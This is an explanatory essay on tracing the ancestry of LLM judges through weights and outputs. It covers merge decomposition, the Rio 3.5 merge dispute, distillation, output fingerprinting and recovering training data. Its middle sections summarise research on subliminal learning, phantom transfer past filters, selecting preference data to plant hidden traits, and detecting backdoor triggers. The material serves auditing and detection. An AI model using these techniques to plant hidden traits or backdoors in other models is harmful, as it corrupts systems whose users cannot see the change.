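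Strong correlation causes a milder version of the same problem. If two task vectors have correlation $\rho$, random errors in their estimated shares are $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times as large as for uncorrelated vectors. At a correlation of 0.95, where modelDNA starts to warn that the split is unreliable, the errors are about three times as large.

A missing candidate is a more serious problem for the hypothetical judge J. Its recipe is 60% P and 40% U, but U no longer exists, so the team can fit J only with P and the base. If P's and U's task vectors have equal length and correlation $\rho$, the fit will give P a share of

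$$\hat\lambda_P = 0.6 + 0.4\rho.$$

If the two are uncorrelated, the fit estimates P's share correctly and leaves 31% of J's squared change from the base unexplained. If their correlation is 0.5, perhaps because both models learned to grade, the fit puts P's share at 80%. The team would see that something besides P had contributed, but would underestimate how much.

In the uncorrelated case, the unexplained part is 0.4 times U's task vector. If the team assumed that J was an average of two models, it could divide the unexplained part by 0.4, add the result to the base, and get something close to U. But J's maker could also have mixed P with the base and then trained the result, which might leave a similar unexplained part. Even a perfect copy of U would not include a record that U had learned from T's verdicts.

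### Three merges with published recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested decomposition on three public models related to merges. To decide whether a model is a merge, modelDNA scores it by the fraction of the best single parent's leftover error that the best mixture removes. An exact merge scores near 1, and a merge that someone later fine-tuned scores about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tune of one candidate still scores about 0.25, because adding a second candidate almost always improves the fit a little. The tool reports a merge only if the score is at least 0.30.

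The first model, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, combines two Mistral fine-tunes in proportions that change from layer to layer. In the attention matrices, one parent's share goes from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last, rising and falling in between. In the feed-forward matrices, the pattern is reversed. modelDNA recovered the attention curve with a correlation of 0.999 and a largest error of 0.048, and the feed-forward curve with a correlation of 0.970. The feed-forward curve was visibly wrong only at the first layer, where the parents are almost identical and the shares have hardly any effect. The mixture fit the model with 78% less error than the best single parent, so the tool correctly reported a merge.

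The tool also fitted one overall ratio, 64.4% to 35.6%, but the published curves give each parent half when averaged over the layers. The difference may arise because least squares weights layers with larger changes more heavily. A model card that listed only the overall ratio would not show that each parent supplies nearly all of some matrices and almost none of others.

modelDNA estimated the shares of Monarch-7B's parents accurately but could not confirm that the model was a merge. Monarch-7B's maker combined three closely related fine-tunes with DARE-TIES, using weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, with almost nothing for the base. The largest error was 0.011, even though two of the task vectors had a correlation of 0.987. But the mixture removed only 21.9% of the best single parent's error, so modelDNA gave no merge verdict. DARE had deleted 40%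 of the changes at random and scaled up the rest, which adds noise about 80% as large as the original task vector.

This merge therefore scored lower than a typical fine-tune that is not a merge. No threshold on this score alone can separate the two cases, because one low enough to catch Monarch would also label ordinary fine-tunes as merges. Bin Adil and Aamir suggest also looking at the pattern of the leftover errors, since DARE probably leaves a different pattern than later training does.

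The third model, AlphaMonarch-7B, is a descendant of Monarch and not a merge of the listed candidates. When the candidates were Monarch and two decoys, the tool gave Monarch a share of 1.000 and correctly reported a single parent. When the list contained Monarch's parents but not Monarch, the fit spread the shares among these grandparents and gave one of them 0.44. The tool again did not report a merge, but someone who looked only at the shares could easily mistake them for a merge recipe.

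Choosing the candidates is therefore the hard part for an undocumented judge. modelDNA's ordinary scan helps little with a merge of several Llama fine-tunes, because the merge looks like any other Llama descendant.

### Rio 3.5

In June 2026, a dispute over a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government publicly tested decomposition. IplanRio, the city's technology company, released Rio 3.5 Open, a model with 397 billion parameters. The original model card, preserved in Manusagents' copy, *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, describes the model as "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B", credits Alibaba's Qwen team and mentions no other ancestor.

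On June 14, GitHub user 00INDEX (2026) posted a different account on behalf of Nex-AGI, a Chinese lab whose Nex-N2-Pro is a fine-tune of the same Qwen model. 00INDEX says that Rio is a direct merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen and shows no evidence of any training by IplanRio. If so, the original model card named the grandparent, Qwen, but omitted Nex-N2-Pro, the parent that contributed most of the new abilities.

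Nex-AGI presented two kinds of evidence. The first came from Rio's answers. Nex-AGI removed the deployed model's built-in instruction, which began "You are Rio", and asked the model 120 questions about its identity. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy* (2026) reports that the model called itself Nex in 95 answers and Rio in none. These answers are suspicious, but a model trained on Nex's outputs might also call itself Nex without containing any of Nex's weights.

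The second kind of evidence came from the weights and rules out that explanation. If Rio is a merge with a share $\alpha$ of Nex, then in every matrix

$$\theta_{\text{Rio}} - \theta_{\text{Qwen}} \approx \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{Nex}} - \theta_{\text{Qwen}}).$$

Nex-AGI estimated $\alpha$ for different parts of the model and measured the cosine of each fit. A cosine of 1 would mean that Rio lies exactly on the line through Qwen and Nex.

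| Part of the model | Estimated share of Nex | Cosine of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention | 0.585 | 0.986 |
| Linear-attention projections | 0.586 | 0.984 |

Two independent fine-tunes of Qwen would both resemble Qwen, but their changes from it should point in largely unrelated directions. Rio's changes point in almost exactly the same direction as Nex's. According to the post, as reprinted in *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026), this pattern holds in all 60 layers, and other fine-tunes do not fit it. The accusation against Solar lacked this baseline comparison with other fine-tunes.

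Nex-AGI's post on X called the 60/40 split exact, but the estimates are all below 0.59 and differ between parts of the model by more than the spread of 0.0016 reported for the experts. IplanRio may have used a slightly different ratio, or several. The fits also leave between 1.4% and 3.2% of the squared change unexplained. Rounding the merged weights to 16 bits could produce an error of this size if the merge had moved the weights by only about 1%, and a little extra training might also explain it.

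The equation also doesn't establish which model was made from the other. If Rio is 57% Nex and 43% Qwen, then Nex is about 1.75 times Rio minus 0.75 times Qwen, so someone could in theory have made Nex by extrapolating from Rio. But averaging is much more common than extrapolation, and Rio's responses gave its name as Nex, so a merge was the better explanation even before IplanRio confirmed it.

### IplanRio's explanation

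The corrected card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, names both Nex and Qwen and includes an apology. It says that the team merged the two and then used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns from a teacher's assessment of them. It also says that someone mistakenly uploaded the merged model instead of the final distilled one, and that the team will replace it with the right model as soon as possible. AkitaOnRails, who was sceptical of this explanation, notes that the correction appeared about an hour after the accusation and that many of the original weight files then disappeared from the repository.

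IplanRio gave a slightly different account to the Brazilian technology site TecMundo, blaming an operational failure for the release of test files instead of the final version (Gonçalves, 2026, *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*). The company said in its statement that the project's schedule called for distillation after the merge, but this doesn't show that distillation had finished or even begun.

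The weights are strong evidence that the file IplanRio uploaded was almost entirely a blend of Nex and Qwen, and that any further training had changed it very little. This contradicts the original card, which also says the model was "explicitly trained to maximize the efficiency gained via latent reasoning". The analysis came from an interested party, and neither AkitaOnRails nor tarruda repeated it, though tarruda's quantized copy, *Rio-3.5-Open-397B-GGUF*, credits both parents. But IplanRio's admission confirms which models were merged, and anyone with a copy of the withdrawn files can check the proportions.

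The same weights cannot show whether a distilled version existed on the day of the release, because the uploaded file contains no trace of a file that someone failed to upload. They also cannot show whether IplanRio left out Nex by accident or on purpose.

It is also unclear which checkpoint produced the scores on the original card. Rio's listed score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, is 70.8, compared with 52.5 for Qwen. Nex-AGI's *Nex-N2-Pro* card lists 75.3 for Nex on the same test. One might expect a merge to score between its two parents, so the scores could easily belong to the uploaded file. But a distilled version could also have scored 70.8, in which case the card's results would describe a model that nobody outside IplanRio had seen.

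The original card gave anyone who wanted to use Rio as a judge a reason to check whether it favours Qwen's answers. The recovered recipe adds a reason to check whether it favours Nex's. More than half of each change Nex-AGI made is still in the merged weights, but the recipe doesn't show what Nex-AGI trained its model on or what that training rewarded.

If IplanRio publishes the distilled version, comparing it with the withdrawn files would show how much the extra training changed the weights. The comparison would not identify the teacher, which the corrected card describes only as "a stronger model".

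## Descent through outputs rather than weights

If IplanRio did distil Rio 3.5 from "a stronger model", none of that teacher's weights went into Rio 3.5. The same is true of the commercial model T in the hypothetical judge J, and of GPT-4 in the judges trained on its verdicts. Comparing weights can't reveal such a teacher, but similar outputs sometimes can, although these can also come from shared weights or shared data.

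### Why distillation leaves no weight ancestry

In distillation, the student is trained on the teacher's text, or sometimes on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, but receives none of the teacher's weights. Thakur and Khoury therefore classify a student that starts from random weights as unrelated to its teacher, even if it copies the teacher's outputs perfectly.

Most distilled judges start from an existing model instead. A weight test will then find that model and miss the teacher.

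The teacher's preferences can still reach the judge through the verdicts. Suppose T picks the longer answer in 80% of pairs where both answers are equally good. If $p$ is the student's probability of picking the longer answer, training on T's verdicts minimizes

$$-0.8\ln p - 0.2\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.8$. The better the student learns, the more exactly it reproduces the bias. Anyone who has the verdicts can at least measure this bias before training on them.

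### Subliminal learning

Some traits can pass from teacher to student through data that show no sign of them. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025, and later published the work in *Nature*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, saying that it loves cats.
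2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student is a copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B. They also passed on misalignment through number lists. Other researchers have since transferred more complicated traits. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports students that learned to favour specific multi-word phrases. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered ordinary instructions. A student with the same base model learned from those answers and gained 32.5 percentage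 points on letter counting, reaching 59.8%. A control student that learned from the untrained base model's answers did not improve.

Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation, which depends on teacher and student having the same starting weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change $\Delta_T$, and let $G$ be the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the outputs for the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $G\Delta_T$. One step of training to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

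$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, G^{\top} G\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\,\lVert G\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's change never points away from the teacher's, regardless of the topic of the training inputs. If the student starts from different weights, a different matrix replaces $G^{\top}$, and the product can be positive or negative. The argument applies only to a small step, and it doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire any particular trait.

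*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a related account of the experiments with system prompts. An instruction to love cats works roughly like adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activity, and the student learns to add a similar one. The directions helped most in predicting text from the model they came from, which would explain why transfer between different models is weaker. When adding the direction did not produce the trait, as with raccoons and giraffes, the trait did not transfer.

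### When the effect appears

Low-rank adapters make transfer easier, but it can also occur without them. Nief and colleagues replicated the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1, and concluded that it was an artifact of adapters because it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. However, *Subliminal Steering* reports transfer without adapters, and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that full fine-tuning mainly needs far more data. With 25,800 number lists and a separately tuned learning rate for each method, a student with the smallest possible adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, against 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. The easier transfer through adapters is relevant here because many judge makers use them.

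The effect also depends on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. With one adapter size, the students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt but in 12.9% with no system prompt. A judge usually runs with a fixed grading prompt, often the one from its training, so a hidden trait could affect its grades without appearing in casual conversation.

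Direct questions can also miss the trait. Feng and colleagues found that many student models named "Qwen" as their favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's animal when given everyday requests, such as writing a short story.

### How much a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires teacher and student to share a base model. *Beyond Owls* supports this for letter counting. A student based on NVIDIA's Nemotron and trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

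Later experiments found weak transfer without a shared base. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They trained two of these models themselves because the published models that were supposed to differ only in their initial weights had started from the same ones. Across many training settings, they compared students of animal-loving teachers with control students trained on ordinary numbers. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

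| Relationship between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures, with a median increase of 2.5 points in the 14% of students that beat every control. Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting point, though having one makes a large difference. Rare cases were much stronger, and one student with different initial weights and data order gained 61 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate how much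 transfer happens in practice.

A shared starting model largely stopped mattering when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. When Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, which IplanRio says it applied to Rio, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of the signal was less hidden, though, because the teacher gave bears a higher probability even where the text mentioned no animal. Leaving animal names out of the probability comparison greatly reduced the transfer.

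Traits also pass between different base models more easily through richer text than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe a variant called phantom transfer, in which a teacher is told, for example, to favour the United Kingdom and then answers ordinary instructions. A filter and an AI judge remove every answer that seems to refer to the country. Students trained on the remaining answers can still acquire the preference, even if their base model differs from the teacher's. However, people and AI judges can often identify the preference by reading the filtered data, so subtle clues in the text probably explain at least part of the transfer.

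Preference data can carry a teacher model's trait even if the teacher wrote none of it. In logit-linear selection, someone filters existing answer pairs, keeping those where a hidden instruction most increases a model's preference for the winning answer over the losing one. If an instruction to love owls makes the winning answer twice as likely relative to the losing one, the pair gets a high score. Training a student model on the selected pairs can give it the trait. This matters for reward models because developers often use other models to filter preference data, although ordinary filtering does not select pairs for their fit to a hidden instruction.

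### A judge with an unknown base

If a judge's base model is unknown, its users can't tell whether the model that produced its training data came from the same base. The team using J knows that U came from B, but a commercial model like T may also be a fine-tune of an open-weight model. If T also came from B, then U and its teacher share a pretrained base, and hidden traits transfer most strongly between such models. The team can't check this because T's weights are not public.

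The risk is easiest to recognize when a developer labels data with one version of a model and trains another version of it as the judge. Removing suspicious examples would not reliably protect against this, since the number lists in the experiments contained nothing suspicious. The risk is smaller if the judge and teacher have different base models, but the judge can still learn any bias that is visible in the teacher's verdicts.

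Most of these experiments transferred preferences for animals, and none tested whether a hidden trait changes a judge's grades. Verdicts may transmit hidden traits more or less strongly than number lists do. The results are a good reason to test a judge more widely when its base and teacher could be related, but they are not evidence that such a judge is biased.

### Comparing what models write

Output tests ask two models to continue the same text and measure how similar their continuations are. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a measure from population genetics. The similarity between models 1 and 2 is

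$$S = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{t} P_1(t\mid c)\,P_2(t\mid c)}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_{c}\sum_{t} P_1(t\mid c)^2\right)\left(\sum_{c}\sum_{t} P_2(t\mid c)^2\right)}},$$

where $P(t\mid c)$ is how often a model continues text $c$ with token $t$. For example, if one model always continues a text with "cat" and another chooses "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, $S$ is $0.5/\sqrt{1 \times 0.5}$, or about 0.71.

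The test needs only generated text. It samples 32 continuations for each of 128 opening texts, or 4,096 short queries per model, and compares the first four characters of each continuation so that it can handle models that split words into different tokens. Yax and colleagues applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models and mostly recovered the known families. It reconstructed the whole family tree of five Mistral 7B descendants correctly, but it mixed up OPT, Pythia and Falcon models, which have different developers and overlapping training data. Chat services add hidden text to each query, which makes their models harder to compare.

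*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) turned the idea into a statistical test. It counts how often a model and its suspected parent choose the same next token on up to 3,000 random prompts, then repeats the count with each of a set of control models in place of the parent. The test reports a match only if the model agrees significantly more often with the suspected parent than with any control. If a judge agrees with the suspected parent on 60% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 55%, the difference is about 3.9 standard errors, which is easily significant.

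On two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the reported parents were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true relationships. With only four random controls, the share of correct reports fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other. Using more prompts helped the test find more true parents, but it also lowered the share of correct reports because small similarities between unrelated models became statistically significant.

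*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares models in more detail. For each of 250 prompts, such as "The capital of France is", it lists the 20 tokens that each model ranks highest near its final layer. The score for a prompt is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If two lists share 10 tokens, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. This version needs the weights, but Wu and colleagues got similar accuracy from just the five most likely output tokens, which some online services reveal.

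Across 32 models, the test had an AUC of 0.859, meaning that a randomly chosen pair from the same lineage group scored higher than a randomly chosen pair from different groups 85.9% of the time. The AUC doesn't measure how well the test finds a judge's parent, because most same-group pairs are different sizes of model from one series, which usually don't share weights. Wu and colleagues also grouped DeepSeek's distilled models separately from the Qwen and Llama models those models were built on, so three pairs with shared weight ancestry count as different-group pairs.

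The average scores for each kind of relationship are more informative:

| Relationship | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tune and its base | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same lineage group, different sizes | 36 | 0.38 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

Pythia models of different sizes have the highest average, although they can't have inherited each other's weights. The test also gave high scores to models that other organizations had trained on the same data, including one with a very different architecture. After a correction for words that appear in many answers regardless of the prompt, the first two categories are almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.33.

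TokenPrint can still narrow the search for a parent. For all five DeepSeek distillations, the documented base was among the two most similar of 33 candidates, but it came first only once. When Wu and colleagues removed the documented base from the list, another model from the same developer came first in every case. A user who didn't know the parent was missing could easily name the wrong parent.

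All of these tests suit judges that write text. A reward model that returns only a number gives them no words to compare.

### Evidence from the order of training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found direct evidence that shared training data can make one model look descended from another. On the agreement measure of Nikolić and colleagues, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model agreed with one of its fine-tunes on 77.1% of prompts, but with a separately trained Pythia model on 79.8%.

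Their own test avoids this problem by looking for traces of the order in which a model saw its training data. Language models tend to assign slightly higher probability to text they saw late in training. The test takes many training examples $x_i$ with known positions $t_i$, and calculates

$$\rho\big(\ln P_{\text{suspect}}(x_i) - \ln P_{\text{reference}}(x_i),\; t_i\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation, which measures whether two lists rise together. Subtracting the result for an independent reference model allows for the fact that some text is easier to predict. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so a model from an unrelated run should show no correlation with the order, even if it trained on the same text.

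The correlations are only between 0.001 and 0.1, but enough queries make them statistically significant. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, and all but six had p-values of about $10^{-8}$ or less. Some of these models were averages of several fine-tunes, so the correlations can survive merging. The test also found that pythia-2.8b-deduped, which many researchers use, appears to have been trained on the version of its dataset with duplicates, contrary to its name and documentation ($p = 10^{-60}$).

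The tester needs at least part of the original model's training data, in the order it was used. Developers have published this for Pythia and OLMo but rarely for the models behind most judges. Access to the suspect model's probabilities makes the test easier, but generated text can be enough. In one experiment with OLMo-7B, sampling one token after each of three million text openings gave a p-value of 0.00016. When the tester has only text that was already collected, the method that takes less computation needed hundreds of thousands of tokens. Another version needs only a few hundred tokens but requires retraining copies of the original model on reshuffled data.

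A match is also stronger evidence of a training order than of a particular model. Pythia models of different sizes saw the same data in the same order, so a descendant of one could match the order used for all of them. A student trained on a model's outputs might also carry a faint trace of that model's training order. The experiments covered fine-tuned and averaged models, so they don't show whether such a trace survives distillation.

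Another output test requires less. It shares the name *Stemma* with NagaYu's weight-comparison prototype but works differently. The tester needs next-token probabilities from the suspected source but only text from the other model. The test assumes that nobody has altered the other model's answers to avoid detection.

### Identifying a teacher

Finding a student's teacher is harder than finding its parent, because the student's base model also affects how it writes. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to pick the right teacher from a fixed list of candidates, using students' summaries, answers to questions and responses to instructions. Shared words and phrases were unreliable on their own. Part-of-speech patterns, such as a determiner followed by two adjectives and a noun, were more useful because students tended to copy their teachers' patterns. Such a method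 can't identify a teacher that isn't on the list.

Knowing the base model helps in detecting distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares a student with the model it was before distillation. Distillation can't have caused any similarity to the suspected teacher that the base already had, so an increase in similarity is more informative than the total.

Wu and colleagues show why total agreement with a suspected teacher can mislead. They measured how often each of 13 models began its answer with the same token as DeepSeek-V3, which they treat as the teacher of DeepSeek's distilled models. Four distilled students agreed with it 77% to 85% of the time, but two Qwen3 models that were not in the distilled group agreed 86% of the time. As a group, the students did not stand out significantly ($p = 0.13$). Comparing a student with its base model was more suggestive,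 since the student built on Llama 3.1 8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 79% of the time, compared with 69% for Llama itself. That is only one pair, and other training data could also have moved the student closer to DeepSeek-V3.

### Combining weight and output tests

Using both kinds of test helps tell some of the explanations apart. Suppose a user compares a judge with a candidate relative, M, and has a good baseline for each test.

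| Do the weights match M's? | Are the outputs unusually similar to M's? | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Shared weights, with or without further learning from M |
| Yes | No | Shared weights, followed by training that greatly changed the outputs |
| No | Yes | One model taught the other, both had the same teacher, or their data overlapped |
| No | No | No detectable relationship, though M may have taught the judge something the prompts didn't test |

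The combination separates weight ancestry from the other explanations fairly well, as it did for Rio and Nex. The third row remains ambiguous, though a test of training order can help if M's data are public. If that test finds no correlation, overlapping data remain a good explanation, but a teaching relationship is still possible because distillation may erase the trace.

The tests also can't show that a model wrote its own training data. If a developer fine-tunes a model on text it wrote, the result will match the original in both weights and outputs, as an ordinary fine-tune would. When M is a commercial model with secret weights, the first column of the table can't be filled in, so shared weights remain a possible explanation for similar outputs.

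The team using J can't compare J's weights with T's, but it can compare their outputs. It should first measure how often P and several other fine-tunes of B agree with T. If they agree on 60% to 64% of prompts and J agrees on 70%, something in J's history has probably moved it towards T. Comparing verdicts would be more useful, especially on pairs where T disagrees with careful human graders, because U learned T's verdicts and not its prose. If J repeats T's mistakes much more often than P does, the team has good evidence of a connection to T, and a practical reason not to let J grade a chatbot that runs on T. The result would not show whether U's labels came from T itself or from another model that had learned from T.

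## Inferring training data and objectives from changes in the weights

The tests so far can connect J to B, and perhaps to T, but they can't show what text J's makers used for training or what the training rewarded. If a judge's parent is available, the difference between the two models' weights, called the task vector, is another source of evidence. Researchers have tried to infer the training data, newly learned behaviour and training objective from this difference. They have had some success with models that went through one known training step, but many judges have gone through several.

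### Recovering training data

Each training example pulls a model's weights in a particular direction. The gradient of the loss on example $x$, written $\nabla\ell(x)$, points in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting $x$, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Someone who has the weights before training, $\theta_0$, and after it, $\theta_f$, can look for texts that would pull the first towards the second:

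$$\text{score}(x) = -\nabla\ell(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0).$$

Suppose training changed two weights by (0.10, 0). A text that would move them by (0.02, 0.01) scores 0.002, and a text that would move them by (0, 0.03) scores 0.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method called SELECT. The fine-tuned model first labels a large collection of public texts. SELECT then picks texts whose combined gradient updates point from the parent's weights toward the fine-tuned model's. It computes these updates at several points on the straight line between the two sets of weights, because a text's gradient changes during training. The method assumes the tester knows which optimizer the developer used and for how many steps.

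In one test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, to sort news articles into four topics. SELECT chose 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, none from the real training data. A new model trained on those passages sorted 80% of articles correctly, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. Both gaps were wider on a task with 14 categories, where the scores were 60% for SELECT's passages, 40% for random ones and 88% for the real data. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on web documents, SELECT reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data.

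Taking the texts with the highest scores did worse than choosing at random, at 48% on the news task, because those texts were too similar. The published formula doesn't show how SELECT avoids this. A sum of scores is largest when it contains the highest individual scores, so the code probably normalizes the total.

SELECT finds substitutes for the training data, not necessarily the original texts. In the Llama experiment, the selected texts trained a much better model than random texts did, although they were hardly closer to the real training data (a distance of 1.329, against 1.331 for random texts). The method got better at locating real training examples as their share of the candidate texts grew, so it would be more useful to someone who already suspects a particular public dataset.

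SELECT's labels come from the fine-tuned model, so if it were applied to a judge, the recovered dataset would contain the judge's own verdicts. It could not show whether people or GPT-4 had supplied the original verdicts used to train the judge.

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, ask an easier question: if the training data came from several known sources, how much came from each? Their method has three steps:

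1. It computes 15 evenly spaced points between the parent and the fine-tuned model, to stand in for the checkpoints that the developer never released.
2. At each point, it measures how strongly sample texts from each source would pull the weights towards the finished model.
3. It converts these measurements into shares, using either a fixed formula or a small neural network trained on models with known mixtures.

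Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2 small, two early, very small language models. They treated the categories in each of four classification datasets, such as news topics or review ratings, as separate sources. For each dataset, they fine-tuned both models on 40 different mixtures of 5,000 examples. The table shows the average error in each category's estimated share.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 small |
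|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

With an error of 0.046, WARP might estimate a true share of 25% as 20% or 30%. Membership inference, the main competing method, looks for sample texts that the fine-tuned model predicts much better than its parent does. WARP's average error was about a quarter lower, but membership inference was more accurate in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The paper's table doesn't support the reductions of 35% and 30% given in the paper's text.

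WARP needs the parent, a list of every possible source and a labelled sample from each. Its estimated shares always add up to 1, so if the list omits a source, WARP divides that source's share among the others. If a team listed two public preference datasets for U but omitted T's verdicts, it would get a plausible mixture of two datasets that U's maker never used.

The sources in these experiments were also fairly easy to tell apart. A dataset of human verdicts and one of GPT-4 verdicts might contain exactly the same answers and mostly the same winners, so training on either could change the weights in almost the same way. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for large models that went through several kinds of training.

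### Traces of newly learned behaviour

Comparing how two models process the same text can show what the later one learned, even if nobody knows which data to look for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their parents on 10,000 random web texts. For the first five tokens of each text, they recorded the activations (the numbers passing through the middle layer) and averaged the difference between the two models. This average difference was related to the fine-tuning even though the web texts were not.

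The researchers interpreted the difference by translating it into the words the model associates with it, and by adding an exaggerated version of it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. They tried both methods on a Qwen model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on number lists, as in the subliminal learning experiments. Reading the lists would not have revealed this preference, but the translated words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the model mentioned a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista.

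Minder and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The 33 fine-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, had each learned false facts, bad advice, a secret word or a love of cats. The agent identified the general purpose for 91% of them when it had the activation results and could ask each pair of models five questions. Without the activation results, it succeeded for 39%, even with 50 questions. It was less successful at identifying details. Even with the activation results, it earned one of the top two grades on a five-point scale for only 30% of the models.

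These traces seem to be a form of overfitting. All the training texts in such an experiment share a theme, so the model can reduce its loss by keeping that theme slightly active all the time. Mixing in unrelated web text weakened the traces, and when the web text made up half the mix, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general purpose of the training. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

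A judge falls somewhere between these cases. Its training data may cover thousands of topics, but nearly all of it has the same form: the model receives answers and returns a grade or a preference. The changes in the weights might therefore show most clearly that the model is a judge, which its users already know. A preference for long answers isn't tied to any one topic and could be much harder to detect. None of the 33 models was trained to grade, so these are guesses.

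*Watch the Weights* (2025) splits the change in a weight matrix into separate directions, ordered by size, and monitors how strongly each incoming prompt activates them. In a model with a backdoor, which behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the prompt, one of these directions clearly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. The method could flag prompts that contain the trigger in a judge that an attacker had corrupted, but it wouldn't reveal who had put the trigger there or what the rest of the training data contained.

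### What the pattern of changes shows about the objective

Reinforcement learning usually changes far fewer of a model's stored weights than supervised fine-tuning does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. It treated a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001, and it counted preference-based methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) as reinforcement learning.

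| Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and preference-based training, ten models | 68.5% to 96.0% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 6% to 15% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers | 69.4% and 91.2% |
| DPO on answers unlike the model's own | 6.8% and 7.7% |

The last two rows contradict the simple test for reinforcement learning that the first two suggest. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that the objective mattered less than whether the training text resembled what the model would already have written. Such text requires only small adjustments to the weights, whatever the training method.

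*The Path Not Taken* (2025) later questioned this measurement, pointing out that a fixed cut-off is unreliable for bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most released models use. The gaps between neighbouring bfloat16 values are smaller for smaller weights. A weight near 0.001 can move to the next value with a change of less than 0.00001, which the original method would have missed. In a corrected count, supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged and reinforcement learning left 36% to 92%. These ranges still don't overlap, but they are closer together than in the original count.

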